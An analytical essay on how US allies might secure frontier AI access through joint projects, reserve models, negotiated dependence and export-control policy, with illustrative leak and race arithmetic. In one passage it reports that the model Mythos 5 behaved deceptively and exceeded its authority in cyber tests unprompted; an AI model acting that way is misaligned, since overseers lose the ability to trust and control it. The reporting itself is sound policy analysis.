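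A gate is also useful only while nobody else gives the capability away. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July 2026. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in widely used browser software, Kimi never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven for the strongest closed models, which the testers ran with some safeguards off. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. American gates were therefore still protecting a real advantage that summer, though Kimi's one success on the network was the first that testers had seen from a model anyone can download.

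## Joint AI projects and reserve capacity as alternatives to American permission

As long as American companies own the best models, a better lock only changes how Washington gives or refuses permission to use them. Allies could also try to need that permission less. Under proposals written since 2024, they would buy into an American project, build a frontier model without the United States, keep enough capacity in reserve to replace a model they lose access to, or accept their dependence and bargain over its terms.

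### An American-led project with paying allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, the leading Western AI and chip companies, and allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, France and the Netherlands. The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of espionage. Its members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one very large computing cluster and train a model on it. If this pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Chip makers might eventually sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and AI companies would then move their largest training runs into it.

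Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions in a joint project and to notify or consult its allies, because voting rules risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. This is probably realistic, since the Multilateral Force failed partly because nobody found an acceptable rule for authorizing a launch. Allies could object or leave. The clusters would be in the United States, American security agencies would guard them, and the US government would get the earliest and fullest access to the models.

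In 2024 Belfield expected a leading training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade. A computing cluster usually costs about ten times as much as a run on it, so the members' shared bill could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He sets no date for a first model and acknowledges that such institutions may take years or decades to build.

The most serious American objection is that more partners means more people who could steal the model. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the wartime bomb project, was a British citizen. Belfield replies that Washington already shares its most sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and could require the same vetting for a joint AI project. He also points out that in 2024 no AI company could reliably defend against criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone foreign intelligence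 services. A government-guarded project with allied staff might well be safer than a private one without them. But researchers would have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and ask permission to travel, and many of the best might go elsewhere.

Washington might also prefer to work alone. The allies' bargaining power comes from Dutch chip-making machines, Taiwanese chip factories, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. They could threaten to put these resources into a project of their own, though Belfield concedes that East Asian governments would hesitate to defy the country that defends them against China. He ranks an allied project above a purely private or purely American one for safety and legitimacy, but below both for feasibility.

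### What the F-35 partners got for their money

Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied money. The programme has three tiers of partner. A country's tier reflects how much it paid and affects how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft.

The partners in the F-35 programme got a very good aircraft, but the United States kept the source code for its main software. An air force must keep reprogramming the F-35 to get the most from it. Australia and Britain set up a laboratory to produce the aircraft's mission data, the files that help it recognise threats. The laboratory is in the United States, according to Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds*. In 2019 Washington expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system,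 although Turkey had helped pay for the fighter and made parts for it.

The comparison describes the distribution of power in an American-led AI project well, but it makes the allies' position look safer than it might be. An F-35 on an Australian runway can still fly the day after a quarrel with Washington, whereas access to a model hosted in the United States can end within minutes. If licensed bodies in each country held the weights, as Belfield suggests they might, the model would, like the aircraft, keep working without American help. But it would become outdated much faster. The Lowy Institute warns that a country could negotiate perfect access to a model and find that a successor had replaced it within six months. An ally that pays for a share of the cluster therefore needs a right to both current and future models.

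### A frontier model without the United States

Sophia Hatz, who reviewed the research comparing AI with nuclear weapons, now proposes with Andersson Lipcsey in *Access is Not Safety* that mid-sized states pool computing power, energy, researchers and data without the United States. They argue that a country like Sweden otherwise has to choose between depending on foreign models and falling behind without them. A small group could start and admit others later. Sweden, for example, might contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and another member more chips.

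*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project whose members would jointly control access to the model. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it. Appointed managers would run the project from day to day, so governments would not have to agree on everything. Under its plan, members would be guaranteed access, which no American programme now offers its allies.

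Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give a second reason for building a model, which even a good access agreement would not remove. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 behave deceptively and exceed its authority in cyber tests without anyone prompting it to. A country that only uses the model has no say in which behaviour its developer rewards during training. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey admit that a multinational developer would not automatically be more careful, and another developer might add to the race.

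Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include, for example, a Frenchman who has spent fifteen years in California. The figure overstates the supply of researchers because it covers everyone a project could try to recruit, and many of them already have very well-paid jobs.

Computing power is the hardest thing to find. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) measures it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

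| | Europe | United States | Europe as a share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 123,000 | 1.4 million | 9% |
| 2030, with planned capacity | 3.2 million | At least 19.4 million | At most 17% |

Europe would improve its relative position, but the absolute gap would grow from about 1.3 million chips to more than 16 million. Europe's 2030 figure also includes data centres that are likely, but not certain, to be built.

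Europe's chips are also scattered. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange corrections after every step, so they have to be close together. In distributed training, each data centre trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the centres exchange and average the accumulated changes. If they do this every 100 steps, the links between them carry roughly a hundredth of the traffic. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele find that this would also make it easier to get electricity, because utilities are more willing to connect several small sites than one enormous one, and political support, because more countries would get a data centre.

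Distributed training does not increase the supply of chips, however. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also concede that nobody has shown the newer methods working at the scale of the largest models. Belfield cites an early experiment in which a small model took about twice as long to train this way. The methods have improved a great deal since, but a government would be betting billions of euros that they keep working at a much larger scale.

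The partnership would also buy its chips from American companies, which would give Washington indirect control over it. Chips already in a European data centre would keep working after an American ban, but the partnership could not expand. Renting computing power from American companies would be riskier. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) notes that the bill the House of Representatives passed in January would let the Commerce Department license remote access to American technology.

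### What reaching the frontier would cost

Abecassis and colleagues forecast that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. The EU has already committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure, so the project looks affordable on these figures, although a leading developer carries out several such projects a year and also pays for failed experiments.

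Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates the cost of the whole enterprise at about $500 billion over four years.

| What the money would buy | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million current chips, in reasonably secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Cheaper electricity, compensation and other payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff, including payments for the shares they give up by leaving American companies | 65 |
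| Parts of existing AI companies such as France's Mistral | 25 |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity supply and running costs | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if all went well. He warns that his chip figures might be far off. He also doubts any government will do this, and he offers the plan partly to show how unserious cheaper plans are, so he had no reason to keep the total down. Even half his total would be many times what the EU has committed.

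The strongest objection is that Washington could stop the project by refusing to sell it chips or by offering one member a private deal. Leicht expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to be unreliable members because they need American protection, which would leave the EU, Canada and Australia. He replies that members could threaten to withhold the raw materials and Dutch machines that American chip companies need, and that Nvidia would then lobby for the project because it would rather have another customer than a supply crisis. This might work while Washington doubted the project would succeed. As the project neared success, American officials would have more reason to stop it, and members would have put most of their bargaining power into a single threat. Leicht calls the bet highly risky.

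### AI latency: a replacement kept in reserve

A reserve would be much cheaper. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, want Europe to use American models in normal times and to keep the ability to build a "good enough" one quickly if it loses them. They call this AI latency, after the position of Japan, which has a large civil nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium but no bomb. A coalition of willing countries would need five things:

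1. A permanent laboratory that distils and adapts the best models with published weights. Singapore's SEA-LION programme already does this, starting from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.
2. Shared computing power and good datasets on the members' own soil.
3. People who know every stage of building a model, from preparing the data to testing the result.
4. Governments that buy some open-source AI and regularly practise switching from one supplier to another.
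5. An agreement on when to activate the reserve.

Each government would control its own copies, and nobody could withdraw weights that it had already downloaded. The supply of newer weights is less certain. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous, and they note that Llama's licence bans most military uses. A reserve model also needs replacing every few months, unlike Japan's plutonium, which will last for decades. A government would have to keep paying for the reserve through long periods when nothing had gone wrong.

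Ward-Jackson and McBride give no price for latency. They compare it with a full set of European digital technology, from chips to software, which by one estimate would take $300 billion and ten years. They don't say how quickly the reserve could produce a new model either, but the European chip figures allow a rough calculation. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. All 123,000 of Europe's chip equivalents together would then manage

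123,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which regulators in 2024 treated as the frontier, would take about 24 days. A run ten times larger would take nearly eight months. If the coalition could take over only a quarter of the chips, the smaller run would take three months and the larger one more than two and a half years. These estimates assume that the chips work together perfectly, and they leave out testing. A model built from scratch in a crisis would therefore probably be well behind the frontier, and would arrive months late.

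The American model Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days in June 2026, which was too short a time to build a European replacement. Practice at switching suppliers would have been far more useful, and it is the part of the plan that a single ministry could start alone.

Members would find it hard to agree on the trigger. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest criteria such as sudden export restrictions or a loss of access that affects critical sectors. They also want an equivalent of Article 5, NATO's promise that an attack on one ally is an attack on all. The June order would have met the first criterion within hours. Agreeing to respond to a cut-off aimed at one member would be harder, because the others would have to anger Washington while their own access still worked. Article 5 lets each ally decide what help to give, and an AI version would probably do the same.

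Leicht makes the best case against a reserve. He argues that if Washington withholds models that decide wars and economies, a weaker model won't make up for the loss, and if it doesn't, allies are better off importing the best ones. A country behind the frontier may also fall further back, because the leading companies use their own best models to speed up their research and already restrict outsiders from doing the same.

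A model can be useful without being the best, so this objection is not decisive. Most of what a ministry or a power company does with AI is routine, and Ward-Jackson and McBride want a reserve to "keep the lights on in a crisis". The objection is much stronger for cyber defence, where Kimi K3 did far worse than the strongest closed models in the British and American tests of July 2026. A defender who had to fall back on Kimi would probably miss flaws that an attacker with a better model could find.

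### Managed dependence: bargaining over the terms

An Australian proposal accepts that the United States will keep the key. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* rejects a plan to spend up to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories", because the money would buy only a second-rate model. Australian-owned data centres would still need American chips. Australia should therefore seek the same models that Americans get, and enough computing power at home to run them for sensitive work, by negotiating with three parties:

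- The US government would name access to frontier AI as a priority in a technology agreement, and exempt Australia from export controls on models.
- American AI companies would promise new releases without delay, including versions for classified networks.
- The large cloud companies would guarantee capacity and prices in return for land, electricity and planning permission.

The centre wants Australia to make itself indispensable and rules out threats, which it thinks would destroy the trust that makes Australia valuable. It looks for things the AI supply chain needs, engineers can't design out and few other countries can supply. The best example is neodymium and praseodymium, metals used in magnets. The centre projects that Australian companies or mines will account for about 68 per cent of the processed supply from outside China in 2030. For gallium, which chip makers use, the share would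 be about 32 per cent, or 55 per cent with a second refinery.

Australia could also host the data centres in which American companies train their models. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, has asked Anthropic to make the country its "second home", according to the Lowy Institute. A company would find it hard to abandon expensive chips on Australian soil. The centre's third idea, specialising in security tests of new models, looks weaker at present, because Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$7.5 million a year and Britain's has about A$132 million.

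The centre gives no total cost, but much of the plan is negotiation and permits, so it should be far cheaper than building a frontier model. It would take time, though. Australia and the United States committed to a technology agreement in October 2025 and were still negotiating it in August 2026, and the extra gallium would not arrive before 2028.

The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* objects that "agency that depends on bargaining is not sovereignty". The centre replies that nobody can offer Australia that kind of sovereignty, and that public agreements and shared infrastructure would make a cut-off harmful to Washington too. That harm might deter an administration, but only one that considered it beforehand, and Leicht believes that in June officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies at all.

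For this reason the exemption from export controls would matter more than everything else in the plan. Washington has set a precedent by certifying Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allowing licence-free defence trade under AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. But the exemption would have to be in a law or regulation that a Commerce Secretary could not override with a letter. A political promise would be much weaker. The United States, for example, suspended its technology agreement with Britain over unrelated trade disputes.

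Another Australian article, The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, proposes that the technology giants reserve part of their new data centres for Australia and that Australia also build its own model. A government could add reserved capacity to managed dependence fairly cheaply, since it already decides who may build data centres. But American companies would still own the reserved machines, and the United States Studies Centre warns that Washington could use its jurisdiction over those companies to restrict computing power in Australia.

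### What European forces could do alone

ICDS (2026), a brief by an Estonian defence institute, considers what European NATO members would need if they had to fight without the United States. It concludes that they must be able to use military AI without American help, above all the advanced models that would coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. These countries are adopting military AI at very different speeds.

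The brief adds a reason for independence besides the risk of a cut-off. Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would follow principles the allies had agreed on. The second Trump administration has prioritized speed and rejected many of the restraints, while European governments still want systems that are safe, transparent and accountable. An ally could therefore have reliable access to an American system but find it difficult to use under its own rules.

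In a war, how soon an arrangement fails would matter as much as who controls it.

| Arrangement | First month after an American cut-off | After a few years |
|---|---|---|
| American-led partnership, with the model hosted in the United States | The model stops | Allies have some experienced engineers but no model |
| American-led partnership, with weights in allied countries | The model keeps running | It is out of date and has no successor |
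| Partnership of mid-sized states | The model keeps running | New models need chips that Washington can withhold |
| AI latency | A weaker model takes over | A better replacement, if the coalition has enough chips |
| Managed dependence | The models stop, unless Washington honours an exemption | Allies still have to bargain |

ICDS wants European allies to build an entire AI ecosystem of their own. Ward-Jackson and McBride consider a similar project unaffordable, and the one ICDS proposes could hardly be ready for a war in the next few years. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, is more hopeful about Britain, which he thinks can develop its own AI while keeping both its autonomy and the American alliance. For the first month of a war, a reserve of downloaded models on European machines is the only one of these arrangements that a European government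 could set up soon and without American consent.

Even a European model would have to work with the rest of NATO's equipment. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* warns that whoever sets the alliance's digital standards will control how its members operate and upgrade their forces. Ukraine made battlefield progress in 2026 without owning a frontier model. The paper argues that commentators underrate how much of that progress Ukraine owes to Delta, its own command system for gathering and analysing battlefield data.

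## Does sharing with allies slow the AI race or spread it?

When Washington shares an AI model with an ally, the ally has less reason to build its own, which may keep another competitor out of the race. But each ally with access is one more place the model can leak from, and an American bloc with a shared model may give China a reason to hurry. The evidence from 2026 is fairly good on leaks, weaker on what allies will build, and very thin on whether China has changed its plans.

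### When an ally builds its own

An ally has a reason to build its own model when the chance of a cut-off, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of building. Suppose, for illustration, that a cut-off would cause the ally a loss of 100 and that an equally good model would cost 30 to build. The ally then has a reason to build if it puts the chance of a cut-off above 30 per cent. If assured access lowers that chance from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, the expected loss falls from 40 to 10, and the ally no longer has this reason to build.

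Allies can also keep a cheap reserve of downloaded models. In a hypothetical case, the reserve costs 5 and recovers 30 of the 100 an ally would lose if it were cut off.

| Chance of a cut-off | Net gain from building an equal model | Net gain from a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 7 |
| 20% | −10 | 1 |
| 10% | −20 | −2 |

At 20 per cent, the ally gives up the expensive project and keeps the reserve. That would be a good result for anyone worried about an AI race, because storing other people's models puts no pressure on frontier AI companies.

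The loss from a cut-off also grows as access improves, because hospitals, banks and armies reorganise their work around a model they trust. If the chance of a cut-off falls from 40 to 10 per cent while the loss rises from 100 to 400, the ally still expects to lose 40 and has a reason to build its own model. Assured access therefore weakens that reason only if it reduces the risk of a cut-off faster than it increases dependence. NATO's cyber defenders, who use 300 billion tokens a month, probably have more to lose now than they did in June.

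The June cut-off must have raised allies' estimates of the risk, but they were already worried. In April, the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) found that fear of dependence was pushing more countries to develop their own AI. Bego thinks competing, politically aligned AI blocs may emerge over time, with systems that don't work together.

Bego also divides the AI race into races to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and she thinks smaller countries are better placed in the last two. An ally that builds a modest model for its own civil service adds to proliferation, but it gives OpenAI or Moonshot little reason to cut corners. Very few allies could afford to join the race to the frontier, which Leicht estimates would cost about $500 billion, so sharing might keep at most one or two serious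 competitors out of it.

An owner that shares and then stops may get the worst of both policies. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb and technical data for making one. It withdrew the promise in 1959, after Soviet engineers had already helped set up much of China's nuclear industry, and China tested its own bomb in 1964. China had wanted a bomb before the withdrawal, but Soviet help had made it easier to build.

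### Counting the ways a model can leak

If each of *n* access points has a chance *q* of a serious leak in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Access points | Yearly chance of a leak at each | At least one leak in a year | At least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 15 | 2% | 26% | 78% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 7% | 31% |

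Nobody knows the real chance of a leak, so the 2 per cent is only an illustration. The last row suggests that fifteen well-guarded sites can be safer than five ordinary ones, so an owner may do better to demand strict security than to keep the list of allies short.

The calculation also assumes that sites fail independently, which is wrong in at least two ways. If all fifteen sites run the same sealed software, one flaw could open them all. In the extreme case where they always fail together, the yearly chance of a leak would be 2 per cent instead of 26. But a spy agency looks for the weakest site, so one careless ministry could cause a leak even if the other fourteen are careful.

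The damage from a leak also depends on what the owner has shared. A thief who breaks into a sealed facility may get the model's weights, while one who steals an account on a hosted model gets only the model's answers.

### Chips in other countries' data centres

No ally is publicly known to have leaked a frontier model's weights. The closest comparison is with advanced American chips, which Chinese companies have used in other countries' data centres.

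Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to send such chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed this in May 2026, after the end of the AI diffusion rule had left some doubt. But a Chinese company could instead rent the chips over the internet from, say, a Malaysian data centre, train a model there and copy the weights home. The May guidance let genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules keep using their chips "until further notice", according to Holland & Knight (2026).

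The notice came in November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions through remote computing in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

- A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
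- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.
- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- The rule also applies if the owner starts serving such customers after buying the chips.
- Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, which means until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

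An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, they would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Twenty such data centres could do it in about six months, but linking them for a single run would probably make them count as one under the rule. The limit therefore obstructs the training of a frontier model, but it doesn't stop a Chinese company from running a finished one, which takes only a few dozen chips.

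The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries. It also mentions reports that Nvidia had $12 billion in chip deals with a Chinese company, Megaspeed, and that some of those chips may have ended up in China.

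This is good evidence that partners can leak a capability on a large scale. But it doesn't fit the leak arithmetic well, because much of this access was ordinary business with paying customers. BIS says some of the earlier arrangements were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster considers that contestable. A government can stop this kind of trade, but not theft, by changing the law. None of the five countries belongs to NATO, so the episode is weak evidence about how a German or British ministry would guard a model.

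In January 2026 Washington also began reviewing direct sales of certain chips to Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The chips include Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100. The conditions are strict, but an ally could fairly ask why Washington treats allied data centres as the main problem.

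The November rule also formally abolished the export classification that the diffusion rule had created for model weights. This changes little in practice, since Commerce was no longer enforcing the diffusion rule, but it leaves the United States with detailed rules for chips and nothing comparable for weights.

### Pax Silica

The United States has also asked its partners to guard the technology together. It leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the founding members in December 2025 as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members as of June 2026, with Germany, India and the European Union among the additions.

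Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department release, lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies, including software and know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications. They also called for stronger enforcement of national laws that protect both, and proposed five working groups to turn this into practical cooperation. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to join a week later, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times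 report.

Pax Silica adds partners and tries to make each one less likely to leak. In the illustrative arithmetic, twenty partners with a 2 per cent yearly risk each have a 33 per cent chance of at least one leak a year. If better security halves each partner's risk, the chance falls to 18 per cent, which is still higher than for five partners at 2 per cent. The working groups would have to cut each partner's risk by more than half to offset the larger membership.

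Signing the declaration doesn't yet earn a country much trust from Washington. Singapore signed on 15 November, and on the same day BIS announced the rule that requires licences for chips going to Singapore. The declaration also does little to reduce the risk of a cut-off. The signatories stressed mutually beneficial access to new technologies, but the United States, which is asking its partners for better security, is not known to have promised any of them that it would keep a model available. They therefore have as much reason as before to keep a reserve.

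### How Moscow reacted to nuclear sharing

The Soviet Union objected above all to West German access to nuclear weapons. In October 1957 Adam Rapacki, the Polish foreign minister, proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of Poland and both German states, and Moscow supported the idea. In March 1958 the West German parliament voted to equip its forces with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, and that November Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave Berlin. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany was central to the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev also wanted to stop East Germans from leaving through the city, so it's hard to say how much of the crisis nuclear sharing caused, but sharing very likely made it worse.

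The Soviet bargain over the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed that Soviet negotiators cared more about who controlled the weapons than about where the Americans kept them. The Soviet Union also copied nuclear sharing. In 1965, for example, it agreed with Czechoslovakia to store nuclear warheads there under Soviet guard, for Czechoslovak forces to deliver in a war.

In March 2023, Putin cited NATO's example to justify stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus. He argued that the United States had done this with its allies for decades, and that Russia would also keep control of its weapons. The example gave him an answer to critics, but it can't explain his timing, because nuclear sharing was more than sixty years old by then and Russia was in the second year of its invasion of Ukraine.

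On this evidence, a rival is likely to object less to an ally that uses a hosted American model than to one that holds the weights and can run them as it likes. If the United States put weights in allied countries, China could cite that as a precedent for doing the same with its own partners. But China needs a precedent less than Russia did, because Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their best models.

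### What China has said and done

China's documented response consists mostly of statements. On 5 June 2026, a week before the American cut-off, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not be owned by major countries or "dominated by contest and rivalry". Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reports that she also promoted China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In September, when reporters asked about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI down, her colleague Guo Jiakun neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports him saying that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and that no single country or company could do this alone. Chinese authorities had published a third version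 of their AI safety framework the day before.

The San Francisco Declaration drew a sharper reply. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the declaration an attempt to turn supply chains into "instruments of strategic competition". It argues that cutting China out would raise costs and deprive other countries' companies of a large market, and it repeats the foreign ministry's position that nobody should form exclusive blocs in AI.

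American officials have given Beijing some reason to be suspicious. The State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies*. But in a speech published as Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, presented it as part of winning the AI race. He also complained that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash", which several allied governments might have said of Washington in June.

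It is harder to find anything that China has done because of allied cooperation on AI. The Chinese editorial cites an Associated Press report that American export controls helped Chinese chipmakers grow faster. If so, China was responding to the denial of chips, and would have had the same reason to do so if the United States had no allies. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed China's technological progress to independent innovation and open cooperation (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026). Nobody has shown that a Chinese developer sped up or spent less on safety because NATO gained access to an American model.

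The declaration did not stop diplomacy either. Four days later, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing nuclear proliferation. Their statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The three leaders may have disagreed about AI or left it for another meeting, so the omission is poor evidence of a Chinese reaction.

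### Formal models of a race

Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models to work out when competitors sacrifice safety. The best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a very powerful AI first. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a competitor wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a competitor's victory as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

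Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It gains from doing so if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e* at most, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
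|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The percentages are useful for the pattern they show, not as forecasts. A leak that halves the leader's advantage over a bitter enemy raises the risk from 60 to 80 per cent. An ally that is equally close behind does no harm if its enmity is low enough, because it would rather see a friend win safely than win dangerously itself. If an alliance makes an outsider more hostile, raising its enmity from 0.4 to 1, the risk rises from 50 to 80 per cent without any change in technology.

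Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because it narrows the gap between the two best teams. If capabilities are spread evenly at random over some range, that gap averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Sharing can therefore help by persuading an ally to drop its own programme, but only if that ally might have come close to the lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualified this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, a small lead improves a team's chance of winning but may not guarantee victory. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads improve that chance more. Information can make a race safer or more dangerous, because competitors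 who learn that they are far apart can be more careful, while those who learn that they are close have a reason to cut corners.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager ask in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) whether a leader can persuade a laggard to leave the race by sharing knowledge with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a bargain of this kind, in which countries that gave up the bomb could get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Such an offer can fail if the help also improves the laggard's chance of winning. In an invented example, a laggard has a 20 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs 10. It expects to gain 10 by racing, so access to the leader's technology that is worth 15 should persuade it to stay out. But if that access also raises its chance of winning to 40 per cent, racing is worth 30, and the laggard has a reason to take the help and race anyway. Hosted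 access gives an ally much of a model's benefit and is safer in this respect than joint development, which also teaches the ally how to build the next model.

The models depend heavily on the idea that there is a decisive prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question that idea in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. The paper first presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

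They reply that racing makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and that arriving first might not bring domination. If these dangers reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to less than 3, racing no longer makes sense against a rival that holds back. It may still make sense against one that races, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. An alliance that advertises itself as a way to win could then lead its rival to expect a race, and so start the one it was preparing for.

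The basic models of the race also leave out customers. The main developers are companies that sell access to allied governments and businesses. Some of that revenue goes into training the next AI system, so sharing could speed up the leading American developers even if it keeps every ally from building its own.

### Which side has the better case

People who think sharing slows the race can point out that after the cut-off, allied governments looked for other suppliers and gave more political support to their own AI models, as the hedging calculation would predict. Allies inside an American arrangement also have less reason to compete, and their researchers, money and chip-making machines can increase the leader's advantage. In the Armstrong model, a bigger advantage lets the leader be more careful. But a real company may use it to get further ahead instead, which is a serious weakness in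 the argument.

The history of rented chips supports the view that sharing spreads the capability. Washington controlled where chips went for years before it effectively controlled who could use them from abroad. Something similar could happen with models if dozens of ministries and contractors have accounts and nobody closely watches what they do with the answers. But Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models at hacking in July 2026, so whatever had leaked by then had not erased the American lead.

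Sharing probably affects proliferation more than the race at the frontier, where American and Chinese companies are the main competitors and no ally is close to joining them. Reliable hosted access gives allies less reason to build their own models and exposes little beyond the models' answers. Handing weights to many governments would itself be proliferation, and would give thieves more copies to steal. For a few close allies, sealed facilities might be worth the extra risk if those allies would otherwise build something less secure themselves.
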